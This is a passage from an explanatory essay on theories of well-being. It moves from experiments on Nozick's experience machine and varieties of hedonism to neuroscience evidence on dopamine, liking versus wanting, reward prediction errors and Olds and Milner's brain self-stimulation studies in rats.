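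A better reply for the list theorist is to choose goods that already involve the person's attitudes, as some versions of the theory do. A man who cares nothing for the people around him doesn't have friends in the full sense, however devoted they are to him. Achievement may likewise require pursuing a goal one cares about. Knowledge is harder to defend this way, because people know many things that don't interest them. The list theorist could drop knowledge from the list, or accept that it does some people very little good.

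### Other reasons for refusing the machine

Hedonists usually reply that people refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. People may distrust the technology, feel they have no right to abandon their families, or have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

Bramble replies that the argument doesn't depend on what anyone would choose. We can ask instead whether plugging in would be best for a stranger, assuming the machine never fails, and most people still answer no. But the feelings that influence our choices might also influence this judgement, and researchers have tried to test this by changing the story.

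In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, de Brigard (2010) asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that scientists had connected them to an experience machine by mistake, and that their life so far had been a computer program. He then asked whether they would want to disconnect. The three versions of the scenario differed in what life outside the machine would be like.

| What waited outside | Chose to disconnect |
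|---|---|
| A life the story did not describe | 54% |
| A maximum-security prison | 13% |
| A millionaire's life in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality were what people cared about most, a large majority should have left in the first and third versions. De Brigard concludes that many people prefer the life they have, and that we cannot treat their refusal of Nozick's machine as evidence that they value reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13%, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was, because most people would try to avoid prison whether or not they valued reality.

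The 54% could even be evidence that people value reality, since these students were willing to give up everything they knew without any promise that the real world would be pleasant. But the groups were too small to be sure, because with about 24 people in each, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Another critic, Smith, objected in 2011 that De Brigard's stories treat relationships differently from Nozick's. Smith's own experiments suggest that this difference exaggerated the apparent status quo bias.

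Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read a version of Nozick's story, 66 (84%) preferred reality to the machine. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that ignored the rules of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might not work properly. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had told readers to set these aside.

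Weijers then wrote a story to reduce these distortions. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. The students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and assuming that the machine worked perfectly. This time 54.5% of the 77 students chose the machine. The result shows that people answer this story very differently from Nozick's. It doesn't show that most people would choose the machine for Boris, because with so few students the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 43% to 66%.

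It is less clear how much of this change comes from status quo bias. In an earlier round in 2011, 48% of 93 students thought Boris should accept a place in a machine. In a version where he had already spent half his life in one, 60% of 124 students thought he should. This 12-point gap is much smaller than the gap between the Boris story and Nozick's, and Weijers calculates that chance could produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time.

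Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, offered people less disruptive alternatives to the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of their participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted a pill that gives pleasurable experiences. Distrust of strange technology may explain part of the difference. But the pill also leaves its user in the real world with real friends and changes only how she feels, so people who value reality have less reason to refuse it. The comparison cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

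Guido Löhr used several versions of the experience machine to test whether philosophers stick to the rules of a thought experiment better than other people, and found them only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople either rejected part of the story or imagined things it did not contain. For example, one philosopher said he chose reality because his girlfriend would be sad.

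### What the surveys can show about value

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that people can choose the machine for Boris and still reject hedonism. Boris's life in the machine is vastly more enjoyable than his life outside, so someone who cares somewhat about reality but more about pleasure should choose the machine for him, just as the woman above should accept 10 units of pleasure in exchange for a real life worth 7. De Brigard's results also fit this explanation, because far more people left the machine for Monaco than for prison.

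Rowland therefore rewrote the Boris story so that both lives would be equally happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three, or 90%, said that Boris should choose the real life. If only pleasure mattered to them, they should have had no preference.

Critics object that Rowland's participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland anticipated this and looked at their written explanations. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself.

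Weijers and Nicholls have a subtler objection to this kind of comparison, which they call the freebie problem. When two options are alike except that one includes something extra, it makes sense to take the extra even if it is probably worthless. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that hedonism is true, but thinks there is a 1% chance that reality is worth 10 units. By choosing the real life, she gains 0.1 units on average and gives up nothing, so she should choose it even though she is almost certain that it is no better.

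This is a good reason not to infer much from the choice alone. It is a weaker objection to the explanations people gave, since someone who was only hedging probably wouldn't write that reality matters in itself. It also doesn't apply to a direct question about whether the two lives are equally good. Together, the surveys weaken the claim that people refuse Nozick's machine simply because they value reality. They don't show that people give reality no value, and Rowland's results suggest that most people give it some.

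None of this settles whether reality is good for people, because those who value it could be wrong even if they were 90% of the population, or right if they were only 10%. If a survey shows that a judgement changes with irrelevant details, there is reason to trust the judgement less, but deciding which details are irrelevant takes philosophical argument. De Brigard treats the reader's starting point as irrelevant, but a person may reasonably want to keep their particular life and the people in it.

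De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the possible explanations, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. Second Life is an awkward comparison with Nozick's machine, because its users meet other real people, and friends there may care about each other even though the setting is virtual.

### Where the judgement comes from

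Even if people consistently judge that contact with reality matters, they might do so for reasons unrelated to whether the judgement is true. Matthew Silverstein suggests that people come to want contact with reality because this desire tends to make them happy, and that their judgements about well-being then follow their desires. Roger Crisp offers an evolutionary explanation, in which early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment became better hunters and won food and status.

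Bramble asks how wanting something for oneself would produce the judgement that it is good for everyone. He shares the judgement about the machine, although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. He also asks Silverstein and Crisp which judgements about well-being we can still trust. This last question is especially awkward for a hedonist, because evolution explains why people think pain is bad for them at least as easily as it explains why they value honesty. The hedonist therefore needs a reason to discount one judgement and keep the other.

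### Bramble's defence of hedonism

Bramble defends hedonism but agrees that plugging into Nozick's machine would not be best for a person, and he argues that a hedonist can accept this. He thinks the machine might be unable to provide the full pleasures of love and friendship, because when someone doesn't really love us, their timing and expressions are slightly off, and this affects how we feel even if we never work out why. His example is Truman in the film *The Truman Show*, who is miserable among skilled actors and falls for the one person on the set who genuinely cares about him.

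This would explain why many people say they would enter a machine if they could share it with friends and family. Bramble asks why, if contact with reality were the good that mattered, other people would be the part of it we mind losing most.

Bramble answers a related objection in the same way. Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies content, unaware that his wife, children and colleagues despise him. Hedonism seems to imply that this man's life went as well as the life of a man who had the same experiences but whose family loved him. Bramble doubts that the two men could have the same experiences, because he thinks no family could fake love convincingly for years.

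One reply is that Nozick's machine works perfectly by definition, so it can provide these pleasures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Bramble ignores the rules of the story, as many of the students did. He answers that if the machine could do this, plugging in would be best, and that people resist this conclusion only because they cannot clearly imagine how the machine would work. To help them imagine it, he describes a machine that calculates every experience you would have had outside and gives you exactly those. He thinks life in this machine would be no worse than life outside, though he admits that not everyone will agree. Most of Rowland's participants presumably wouldn't, since they preferred reality when the two lives were equally happy.

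Bramble also responds to the pleasure machine example. He holds that a pleasure adds to a person's lifetime well-being only if it brings something new in kind or degree. A pleasure that only repeats earlier ones may refresh her, but adds nothing in itself. Bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, while the pleasures of love, learning and art keep changing. A lifetime of identical stimulation would therefore contain very little good.

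If Bramble is right, Edgeworth's method of adding up pleasure from moment to moment is wrong. Ten thousand hours of the same pleasure at height 10 would total 100,000 on Edgeworth's curve, but on Bramble's view only the first experience would add anything directly. To measure a person's good, a brain recording would need to show whether each pleasure differed from all their earlier ones. But it is hard to believe that a woman who has enjoyed the same garden for forty years gained nothing directly from the pleasure of the later summers. Bramble suggests that many such pleasures are subtly new, but this can only reduce the problem.

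### Pleasure taken in something real or worthwhile

Some philosophers keep pleasure at the centre of a good life but think its value depends on what it is about. Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism makes the change Heathwood suggested, giving extra weight to pleasure taken in something true. The deceived businessman is pleased that his family loves him, but they don't, so his pleasure counts for less. Most pleasures in the experience machine count for less for the same reason.

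Fanciullo develops two further versions of hedonism. In objective hedonism, well-being still consists of enjoyment, but an enjoyment adds more if its object is more worthwhile. A person might therefore gain more from enjoying a friendship than from an equally strong enjoyment of a slot machine. Fanciullo prefers reliabilist hedonism, which holds that the objects of enjoyment don't matter and that our intuitions track whatever has reliably led to enjoyment in our own experience. Friends and real successes have reliably brought us enjoyment, but an unfamiliar machine has not, so we judge the machine to be bad for us.

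Pallies (2025) argues in *A Hedonic Subjectivism* that when someone takes pleasure in a thing, the thing itself is good for her. His example is an inexperienced violinist who loves the thought of having the audience's full attention, but is too absorbed in playing to notice whether she has it. If the audience is listening, her life contains an extra good, although she feels the same either way. Feldman would say instead that her pleasure is worth more. Pallies also allows that some things, perhaps knowledge and achievement, are good for people whatever their attitudes.

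These views are easiest to compare in a person who is stimulated but otherwise lives normally. Imagine a gardener whose implant adds a mild pleasure to every day. She knows about it, still goes to work and still sees her friends. In one version the implant gives her a pleasant glow that isn't about anything. In the other it makes her take more delight in her roses. These are the verdicts that the theories seem to imply:

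| View | Bare glow | Extra delight in the roses |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism that adds up pleasure | Counts in full | Counts in full |
| Bramble's hedonism | Counts only while it is new | Counts as far as it is new |
| Truth-adjusted hedonism | Probably counts in full | Counts in full |
| Objective hedonism | Counts for little | Depends on the worth of roses |
| Reliabilist hedonism | Counts in full | Counts in full |
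| Pallies's view | Makes nothing else good for her | Makes the roses good for her |
| Objective list theory | Counts if pleasure is on the list | Counts, perhaps also as appreciation of beauty |

Truth-adjusted hedonism can still place a high value on the gardener's glow, because if she is pleased to be having this sensation, she is pleased about something true. The same goes for someone who knows she is in the pleasure machine, so adjusting for truth answers Nozick's case but not Muehlhauser's. Objective hedonism answers both because it can give a bare sensation little value, but it then needs a ranking of what is worth enjoying, and that ranking draws heavily on list theories.

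Pallies's distinction depends on the difference between what causes a pleasure and what the pleasure is about. If a solar flare made a man feel good, it wouldn't follow that he took pleasure in solar flares. The implant's current causes pleasure in the same way, so the glow gives the gardener no new goods beyond any value pleasure has in itself. But if the implant leaves her with a lasting tendency to delight in her roses, Pallies's view implies that having them is now good for her, even though a surgeon helped bring this about.

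An objective list theorist does not object to either implant as long as the gardener's work and friendships stay the same. If the glow made her stop seeing her friends, he would count the end of those friendships as a loss even if she felt more pleasure overall than before, but a recording of her pleasure would show only the increase.

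## Whether reward signals track pleasure, wanting or learning

Edgeworth's machine would need a signal that rises and falls with pleasure, and so would any recording of the gardener with the implant. Strong later evidence suggests that dopamine is not such a signal, as many neuroscientists in the 1980s thought it was. Researchers still disagree about what dopamine signals instead.

### The claim that dopamine is pleasure

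In the early 1980s the neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, and even of the cues that come before them. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* quotes him as saying that we experience dopamine signals as "pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'".

His main evidence came from neuroleptics, drugs for schizophrenia that block dopamine receptors. Animals on these drugs gradually stop pressing a lever for food, much as undrugged animals do when the food stops coming. *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood* (Liggins, Pihl and colleagues, 2012) adds that low doses made animals press more, so the drugs had not simply left them unable to move. In people, neuroleptics dulled the high that stimulant users got from amphetamine.

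Destroying the dopamine cells has a more drastic effect. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) describes rats that starve to death unless they are tube-fed, although they can still walk, chew and swallow and have food in front of them. These rats may no longer enjoy food, or they may not want food they would still enjoy. Watching them eat, choose or press levers cannot show which explanation is right, because these behaviors show only whether an animal goes after the food.

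### Reading a rat's face

Berridge and Robinson therefore used a test in which a rat tastes something without having to want it. They delivered a millilitre of sugar water or bitter quinine into the rat's mouth through a thin tube over one minute. A mirror under the transparent floor reflected the rat's face into a video camera, and they scored the film in slow motion. They counted tongue protrusions and paw licks as liking, and gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs as disliking. Letting the liquid drip out counted as neutral.

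Researchers injected 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine cells and reported results for the 12 that refused all food for the 17 days after surgery. On average, these rats had lost 74% of the dopamine in the accumbens and 90% in the neostriatum, a neighbouring region involved in movement and habit. They did not differ significantly from healthy rats in the number of liking reactions to sugar, and both groups reacted more to a stronger solution.

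The remaining dopamine might have been enough for normal liking. Only three of the rats had lost more than 99% of their dopamine in both regions, which is a very small group for concluding that liking needs no dopamine.

The facial reactions might also be brainstem reflexes that continue whatever happens in the rest of the brain. Berridge and Robinson tested this by pairing a new, pleasant taste with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Normal rats then start to react to the taste with disgust, but rats whose forebrain has been disconnected do not. The rats without dopamine learned the disgust, so their forebrains still influenced their facial reactions. The tranquilliser diazepam also increased their liking reactions, as it does in normal rats.

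Other experiments, which Berridge and Robinson review, fit the same pattern:

| Treatment | Eating, or working for food | Facial reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying dopamine cells | Stops | Normal |
| Blocking dopamine receptors | Falls | Normal |
| Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine pathways | Rises | No more liking, and perhaps more disgust |
| Morphine | Rises | More liking, less disgust |
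| Diazepam and similar drugs | Rises | More liking |
| Damaging the ventral pallidum | Stops | Disgust even at sweet food |

The evidence on whether blocking dopamine reduces pleasure was once mixed. One laboratory reported that a neuroleptic, which blocks dopamine, gradually reduced liking when a taste lasted more than a few minutes, but a later collaborative study did not reproduce this result. Wise eventually withdrew his claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure.

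Some researchers still infer pleasure from choice. *Pro-dopaminergic pharmacological interventions for anhedonia in depression* (2025) notes that mice on dopamine-raising drugs show a stronger preference for sugar water, and treats this as greater sensitivity to reward. That may be right, but the mice could have wanted the sugar more without enjoying it more.

Morphine, which acts on opioid receptors, increases liking even when researchers inject it directly into the accumbens shell, the site of one of the hedonic hotspots. A hedonist looking for a signal of pleasure would therefore do better to start with these small hotspots than with dopamine. But a hotspot's activity can measure pleasure only if it ordinarily rises in step with pleasure, and the drug's effect on liking doesn't show that it does.

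### Whether the rat feels anything

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that the best evidence for one is what people say they feel. On his view, science cannot establish whether a rat feels anything when it licks its lips. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge replies that nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either, so demanding certainty only about animals is a double standard.

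That is a good reply to LeDoux, but Berridge's view also raises a problem for hedonists. He writes "liking" in quotation marks because he means a process that usually produces conscious pleasure but can occur without it. A recording of "liking" might therefore include unfelt pleasure, as it might on Carruthers's theory.

Berridge supports the idea of unconscious emotion with an experiment on thirsty volunteers, who saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After happy faces, they poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered more money for it, than after neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither kind changed how the volunteers rated their mood. But pouring and paying are measures of wanting, and Berridge explains the result as a change in how attractive the drink was to them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for unconscious wanting than for unconscious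 pleasure.

### Cells that fire before the juice arrives

Schultz's recordings from monkeys raised a separate problem for Wise. Once a light had come before juice many times, the monkeys' dopamine cells fired at the light and often did not respond to the juice. If dopamine were pleasure, these monkeys would have enjoyed the light and often got no pleasure from the juice. Similarly, in rats that had learned to press a lever for heroin, cells that were probably dopamine cells became more active over the 40 seconds or so before each press and less active once the drug was in the body.

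Berridge and Robinson did not think recordings alone could refute Wise. The light might have become pleasant in itself, although this would not explain why it set off a stronger response than the juice. The burst at the light might have briefly suppressed the cells' next response. Some monkeys had done 10,000 to 30,000 trials, and by then reaching for the juice may have become a habit that gave little pleasure.

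The learning account explains well why the cells' response shifts from the juice to the light. The light comes without warning and predicts juice, so it produces a prediction error, while the juice, now expected, no longer does. But Berridge and Robinson's wanting account also explains the shift. The monkey may have come to want the light itself, in which case the cells would be responding to that wanting.

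Experiments that remove dopamine help somewhat in choosing between these accounts. Berridge and Robinson's rats learned to dislike a taste with almost no dopamine, so not all learning about rewards depends on it. But *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* (2024) cites experiments in which animals with blocked or depleted dopamine failed to learn new responses, and others in which stimulating dopamine-rich areas was enough to strengthen a response. These findings are compatible if dopamine is needed for learning what to do but not for learning how good something tastes. The same article lists five proposals about what dopamine does, including pleasure, and notes that several could be true together.

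*The effects of pramipexole on motivational vigour during a saccade task* (2024) describes another possibility, in which short bursts of dopamine signal prediction errors, while its steady background level tracks the average rate of reward and determines how vigorously a person acts. People respond faster when rewards have recently been plentiful, and raising dopamine strengthens this effect. If this is correct, the background level would be a much more promising measure of well-being than the bursts, because it would stay high in a life that was reliably good. So far, however, the evidence is limited to how quickly people respond in laboratory tasks.

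Liggins and colleagues note that unpleasant events can also release dopamine in the ventral striatum, the region that includes the accumbens. A measure that relied on dopamine alone and treated every release as a benefit would sometimes count a harm as a good.

### The sum of prediction errors

Suppose the bursts do carry prediction errors and someone proposes to measure well-being by adding them up. Under the simple learning rule, the total depends only on the learning rate and on where the expectation began and ended:

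sum of errors = (final learned value − initial learned value) ÷ learning rate

Here are four people with a learning rate of 0.5, after enough time for their expectations to catch up with their lives:

| Life | Daily reward | Expectation at start and end | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comfortable | 10 | 10 and 10 | 0 |
| Newly comfortable | 10 | 0 and 10 | 20 |
| Always poor | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
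| Poor, then slightly less poor | Rises from 1 to 3 | 1 and 3 | 4 |

Over a thousand days, the person who was always comfortable receives 10,000 units of reward and the person who was always poor receives 1,000, yet they get the same score. The person whose reward rises from 1 to 3 outscores both. The score reflects how much people's expectations have changed, not how well off they are. It also depends on how quickly they learn. With a learning rate of 0.1, the newly comfortable person would score 100 for the same life because they would take longer to get used to it.

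The moment-to-moment version of the rule makes this less extreme. If a bell announces dinner at unpredictable times, the bell remains a surprise, so it produces an error every day, however well the diner knows what it means. Most lives also include some good surprises. But the score would still depend on how predictable a benefit is as well as how large it is. A friend who visits every Friday would count for less than one who visits just as often without warning, though many people would prefer the reliable friend.

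### Dopamine drugs and what people report

Researchers can raise people's dopamine levels and ask them whether they feel better. The usual drug is L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine.

Liggins and colleagues gave 48 healthy young adults a placebo, 100 milligrams of L-DOPA or 200 milligrams, with 16 people in each group. The volunteers rated their mood before taking the capsules and three times over the next three hours. Neither dose improved their mood. On a scale from depressed to elated, the largest change from the starting score averaged +2.1 points with the placebo, −0.75 with the lower dose and −2.0 with the higher one. These differences could easily be due to chance.

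The experiment had so few people in each group that it could have missed a small effect, though nothing in the results suggests one in the expected direction. Liggins and colleagues did not measure whether dopamine rose, and they kept the doses low to avoid nausea. They also reviewed earlier studies of drugs that act fairly selectively on dopamine. Of the 21 results for positive mood in their table, 17 showed no change, four showed a fall and none showed a rise. Some of these drugs make people feel sick, so the falls may be weak evidence of how dopamine affects mood.

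Sharot, Shiner and colleagues (2009), in *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, found that L-DOPA affected expected pleasure. Sixty-one participants rated how happy they would be on holiday in each of 80 places, such as Greece or Thailand. They took a placebo and imagined holidays in half of the places. Then 29 of them took L-DOPA and 32 took a second placebo, and everyone imagined holidays in the remaining places. The next day, when the drug had left their bodies, they chose between places they had first rated equally and rated all the places again.

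People who had taken L-DOPA now expected more happiness from the places they had imagined while on the drug. Those whose ratings rose were also more likely to choose these places. The second placebo had no such effect, and L-DOPA did not make anyone happier while they imagined the holidays. In Kahneman's terms, the drug raised predicted utility without raising experienced utility.

Sharot and colleagues could not tell whether L-DOPA had strengthened what people learned from imagining the holidays, made the places more attractive, or fixed pleasant associations more firmly in memory. Nobody took the holidays, so the experiment also cannot show whether they would have been better. If L-DOPA raised only people's expectations, they would have been more likely to be disappointed if they had gone.

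Other experiments suggest that dopamine sometimes affects pleasure. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) had volunteers listen to music after taking L-DOPA, a placebo, or risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors. L-DOPA increased the pleasure they reported and risperidone reduced it. Risperidone also acts on serotonin, another chemical messenger, so the L-DOPA result is clearer evidence about dopamine. Rutledge and colleagues found in 2015 that raising dopamine made people about as happy with small winnings from a gamble as they were with larger ones.

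These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Liggins and colleagues, whose volunteers rated their general mood and were given nothing in particular to enjoy. Dopamine might leave mood unchanged but increase the enjoyment of something a person is already listening to or has just won. Music may be a special case, because part of its pleasure lies in anticipating what comes next, so a drug that strengthened anticipation could increase the pleasure too. The results qualify the claim that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure, but they don't restore Wise's stronger claim that pleasure consists of dopamine, which would require every pleasure to depend on it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* cites studies in which lowering dopamine or blocking its receptors left people's liking for food, cocaine and heroin intact but reduced how much more they wanted.

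Some illnesses also seem to separate wanting from liking. According to the same article, many patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease rate tastes such as ice cream as highly as healthy people do, even though they attach little value to pleasures in their lives. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* therefore treats losses of liking, wanting and learning as different problems, and criticises the standard diagnosis of depression for lumping together reduced interest and reduced pleasure. Someone who still enjoys dinner but has lost the motivation to cook it could score low on a measure of well-being that combined the two.

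### An equation for happiness

Even if dopamine is not pleasure, prediction errors might help to determine how happy people feel. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) had people choose between sure sums of money and gambles, and repeatedly asked them how happy they were. They described the answers with this equation:

happiness after trial *t* = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

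Each sum runs over the trials so far, from *j* = 1 to *t*. The terms are:

- w₀, the person's baseline happiness during the task
- CR, the sure sum, if the person took it
- EV, the average payout of the gamble, if the person chose that instead
- RPE, the reward prediction error, or what the gamble paid minus its average payout
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes older trials count for less
- w₁, w₂ and w₃, weights that show how strongly each quantity affects the person's happiness.

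For example, a gamble with an even chance of £10 or nothing has an expected value (EV) of 5. If the weight on EV (w₂) is 0.5 and the weight on prediction error (w₃) is 1, winning adds 0.5 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 7.5 to happiness, and losing changes it by 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. If the £10 had been practically certain, EV would have been about 10 and the error about 0, so winning would have added only about 5. A fully expected good therefore still adds to happiness, although it would add nothing to a sum of prediction errors. With these weights, it adds less than the same good would as a surprise.

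*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) summarises the result as showing that happiness depends on whether things are going better than expected, not on how much people have earned overall. The finding held among 18,420 people who played the game on their phones. In the scanner, activity in the ventral striatum correlated with both the prediction errors and the happiness people reported afterwards.

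Eldar and colleagues propose that mood helps animals learn. If an animal finds more fruit than expected on several trees, it is probably spring, and the other trees will have more fruit too. A good mood makes each new piece of fruit seem better than it is, so the animal's expectations catch up faster. On this theory, mood indicates whether rewards are getting better or worse, not how plentiful they are.

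It also implies that the same event can produce a different signal on a different day. In one experiment they describe, people played slot machines before and after a wheel of fortune won or lost them $7. Among those who called themselves emotionally unstable, winning on the wheel raised their mood and the striatum's response to later payouts. They later preferred the machines they had played in a good mood, although the other machines had similar chances of paying. Someone who saw only the brain signal could have concluded that the machines played after the win were better, when the difference came from the wheel.

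### Winning or winning a lot

Gambling tasks usually mix up two kinds of surprise: whether a person wins and how much. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, designed a task to separate them. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won. These amounts were unrelated to the cars' chances of winning, which players had to learn from experience. The task had two versions of 80 races each. In one, the better car won 80% of the time. In the other, the car more likely to win switched every 20 races. Players rated how happy they were every three or four races.

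Suppose a player thinks her car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins. The error in her estimate of the chance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. The error in the reward she expected is 10 − 8 = 2 points if the prize was 10 points, but 80 − 64 = 16 points if it was 80. Only the error about the chance helps her bet better next time, because she can see the next prize on the screen.

Players did take the prizes into account when choosing a car, but their happiness followed errors about the chance of winning more closely:

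| What the model of happiness used | Variation explained, steady task | Variation explained, changing task |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about reward size | 38% | 39% |
| Errors about the chance of winning | 50% | 44% |
| Estimated chance plus errors about it | 58% | 62% |
| Wins and losses only | 57% | 63% |

Errors about the chance of winning thus explained 12 percentage points more of the variation in the steady task and 5 points more in the changing one. But the model in the bottom row, which ignored the players' expectations and used only their recent wins and losses, did about as well as the best model that included expectations. After allowing for the number of terms in each model, Blain and Rutledge found that the model with expectations was slightly better in the steady task, and neither was clearly better in the changing one. The title of their article therefore goes too far. Winning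 is a reward, and players in the steady task averaged 64 on a 100-point scale after a win and 35 after a loss. The experiment gives strong evidence that the size of the prize mattered little, but much weaker evidence that expectations mattered.

The weights in the steady task show how much expectations mattered if the better-fitting model is right. The estimated chance had an average weight of 0.74, measured from an even chance, and the error had a weight of 1.32. A race would then change a player's happiness by these amounts, in standard deviations of her own ratings:

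| Estimated chance of winning | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.66 | −0.66 |
| 80% | +0.49 | −0.83 |
| 100% | +0.37 | −0.95 |

A win the player was certain of still lifts mood more than half as much as a win at even odds. The effect of each race also fades quickly, falling to about 59% of its size after the next race.

Happiness did not simply follow the learning process. Players learned about three times as fast in the changing task, where recent results were more informative, but their happiness depended on about the same number of past races in both tasks. Players who learned faster did not react more strongly to errors.

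Applying these results to a whole life would be risky. The players were healthy adults aged 18 to 35 who were each paid £10 for taking part. If the points made no difference to that payment, it isn't surprising that 80 points felt much like 10. A salary or a diagnosis might be very different. Blain and Rutledge expect the size of a reward to matter more when people have to learn about it, and earlier gambling experiments did find that size mattered. Blain and Rutledge also cite a study in which students' emotions after an exam depended on how their marks compared with their expectations, which suggests that surprise matters outside the laboratory too.

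### Consequences for the four views

Hedonists can't use dopamine as a direct measure of pleasure, but this doesn't affect their ethical claim that pleasure is what is good for people. If people enjoy a good thing less once they expect it, a comfortable life contains less pleasure than its comforts suggest, and an accurate measure of pleasure should show this. Hedonists may therefore have to accept the signal's weaker response to expected rewards, which looked like a fault.

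The happiness equation cannot give the hedonist's total, however. If someone's expectations are accurate, her prediction errors average about zero over many years, so the total depends mainly on what she expects and on her baseline, w₀. The equation doesn't explain why one person's baseline is higher than another's. In their main analysis, Blain and Rutledge also rescaled each player's ratings to have the same average and spread, because people use rating scales differently. That is sensible for studying changes within a person, but it removes the differences between people needed to compare their well-being.

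Prediction errors are a problem for the view based on the innate reward function because they leave out the part of the reward that a person expected. A researcher who could also record the learned value could add that part back. On the fourth sip of juice in the first example of learning, the error was 1.25 and the learned value was 8.75, which add up to the full reward of 10. This would require two recordings on the same scale, and it would recover only what the brain treated as a reward. A defender of the view would still have to show that those things were good for the person. Blain and Rutledge cite evidence that midbrain dopamine activity accompanies the search for information about a coming reward, even when the information is of no use in getting it. This helps the view because it fits the idea that curiosity is an innate reward.

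Even if dopamine tracks wanting, it may not track the kind of wanting that matters to desire theorists such as Heathwood. He requires that the desired thing appeal to the one who wants it, and food hardly appeals to a rat that eats eagerly under stimulation while making faces of disgust. Sharot and colleagues' experiment raises a different problem for desire theories. A single dose of L-DOPA changed which holidays people preferred, without giving them any new information about the places. Either the drug changed which holiday would be better for them, or the theory needs a reason not to count those preferences in full, which was already hard to find in the case of the teacher with the implant.

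An objective list theorist needs these signals least, but could still use prediction errors as a sign of sudden change, such as the loss of a job or the end of a friendship. Prediction errors would be a poor guide to harms people have got used to. A widower who has had no visitors for years, and expects none, may produce no more error on an afternoon alone than his neighbour does when her daughter visits as usual.

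## What direct brain stimulation did to animals and patients

An electrode acts on the reward system much more directly than a capsule of L-DOPA, and researchers can let the animal or person control the current. In the 1950s, rats pressed a switch to stimulate their own brains thousands of times an hour. One patient later pressed hers all day, and others asked their doctors to leave the current on or turn it up. This behavior doesn't prove that the current made these people better off, because someone can seek stimulation, and even beg for it, without enjoying it.

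### Rats with a switch

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University, when they aimed an electrode at a part of a rat's midbrain that helps control sleep and missed. Olds described the experiments in a 1956 article, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces in part. Whenever the rat went to one corner of a large box, the experimenters passed a mild current into its brain, and it kept going back there. On the second day they began steering it around the box by rewarding each step in the direction they wanted. Later they withheld its food for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. They turned on the current when the rat was halfway down the right arm, and it always stopped there and never went on to the food.

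Next they let rats work the switch themselves. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, gave 15 rats a lever that switched on the current for hours at a time and then, for a shorter period, did nothing. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that they divided each period into 30-second intervals and counted the share in which the rat pressed at least once. These are some of the results, as SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* lists them:

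| Electrode site | Rats | Lever working | Lever switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

Stimulating the septal area, deep in the front half of the brain and close to the nucleus accumbens, had the strongest effect. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, part of the hearing pathway, pressed the lever only when it delivered no current, which suggests that they disliked the stimulation.

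These percentages are the same whether a rat presses once in half a minute or thirty times, so Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported pressing rates. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With electrodes in one part of the tegmentum, near the top of the brainstem, they pressed up to 7,000 times an hour, or almost twice a second. Rates of around 5,000 were common at the back of the hypothalamus. At its front they ranged from 400 to 1,100, and at the very front of the brain they fell to about 200. Olds also describes an early attempt to sample the middle and front of the brain more or less at random, with 76 electrodes. Rats sought stimulation at 36 of these points, avoided it at 11 and did neither at the other 29.

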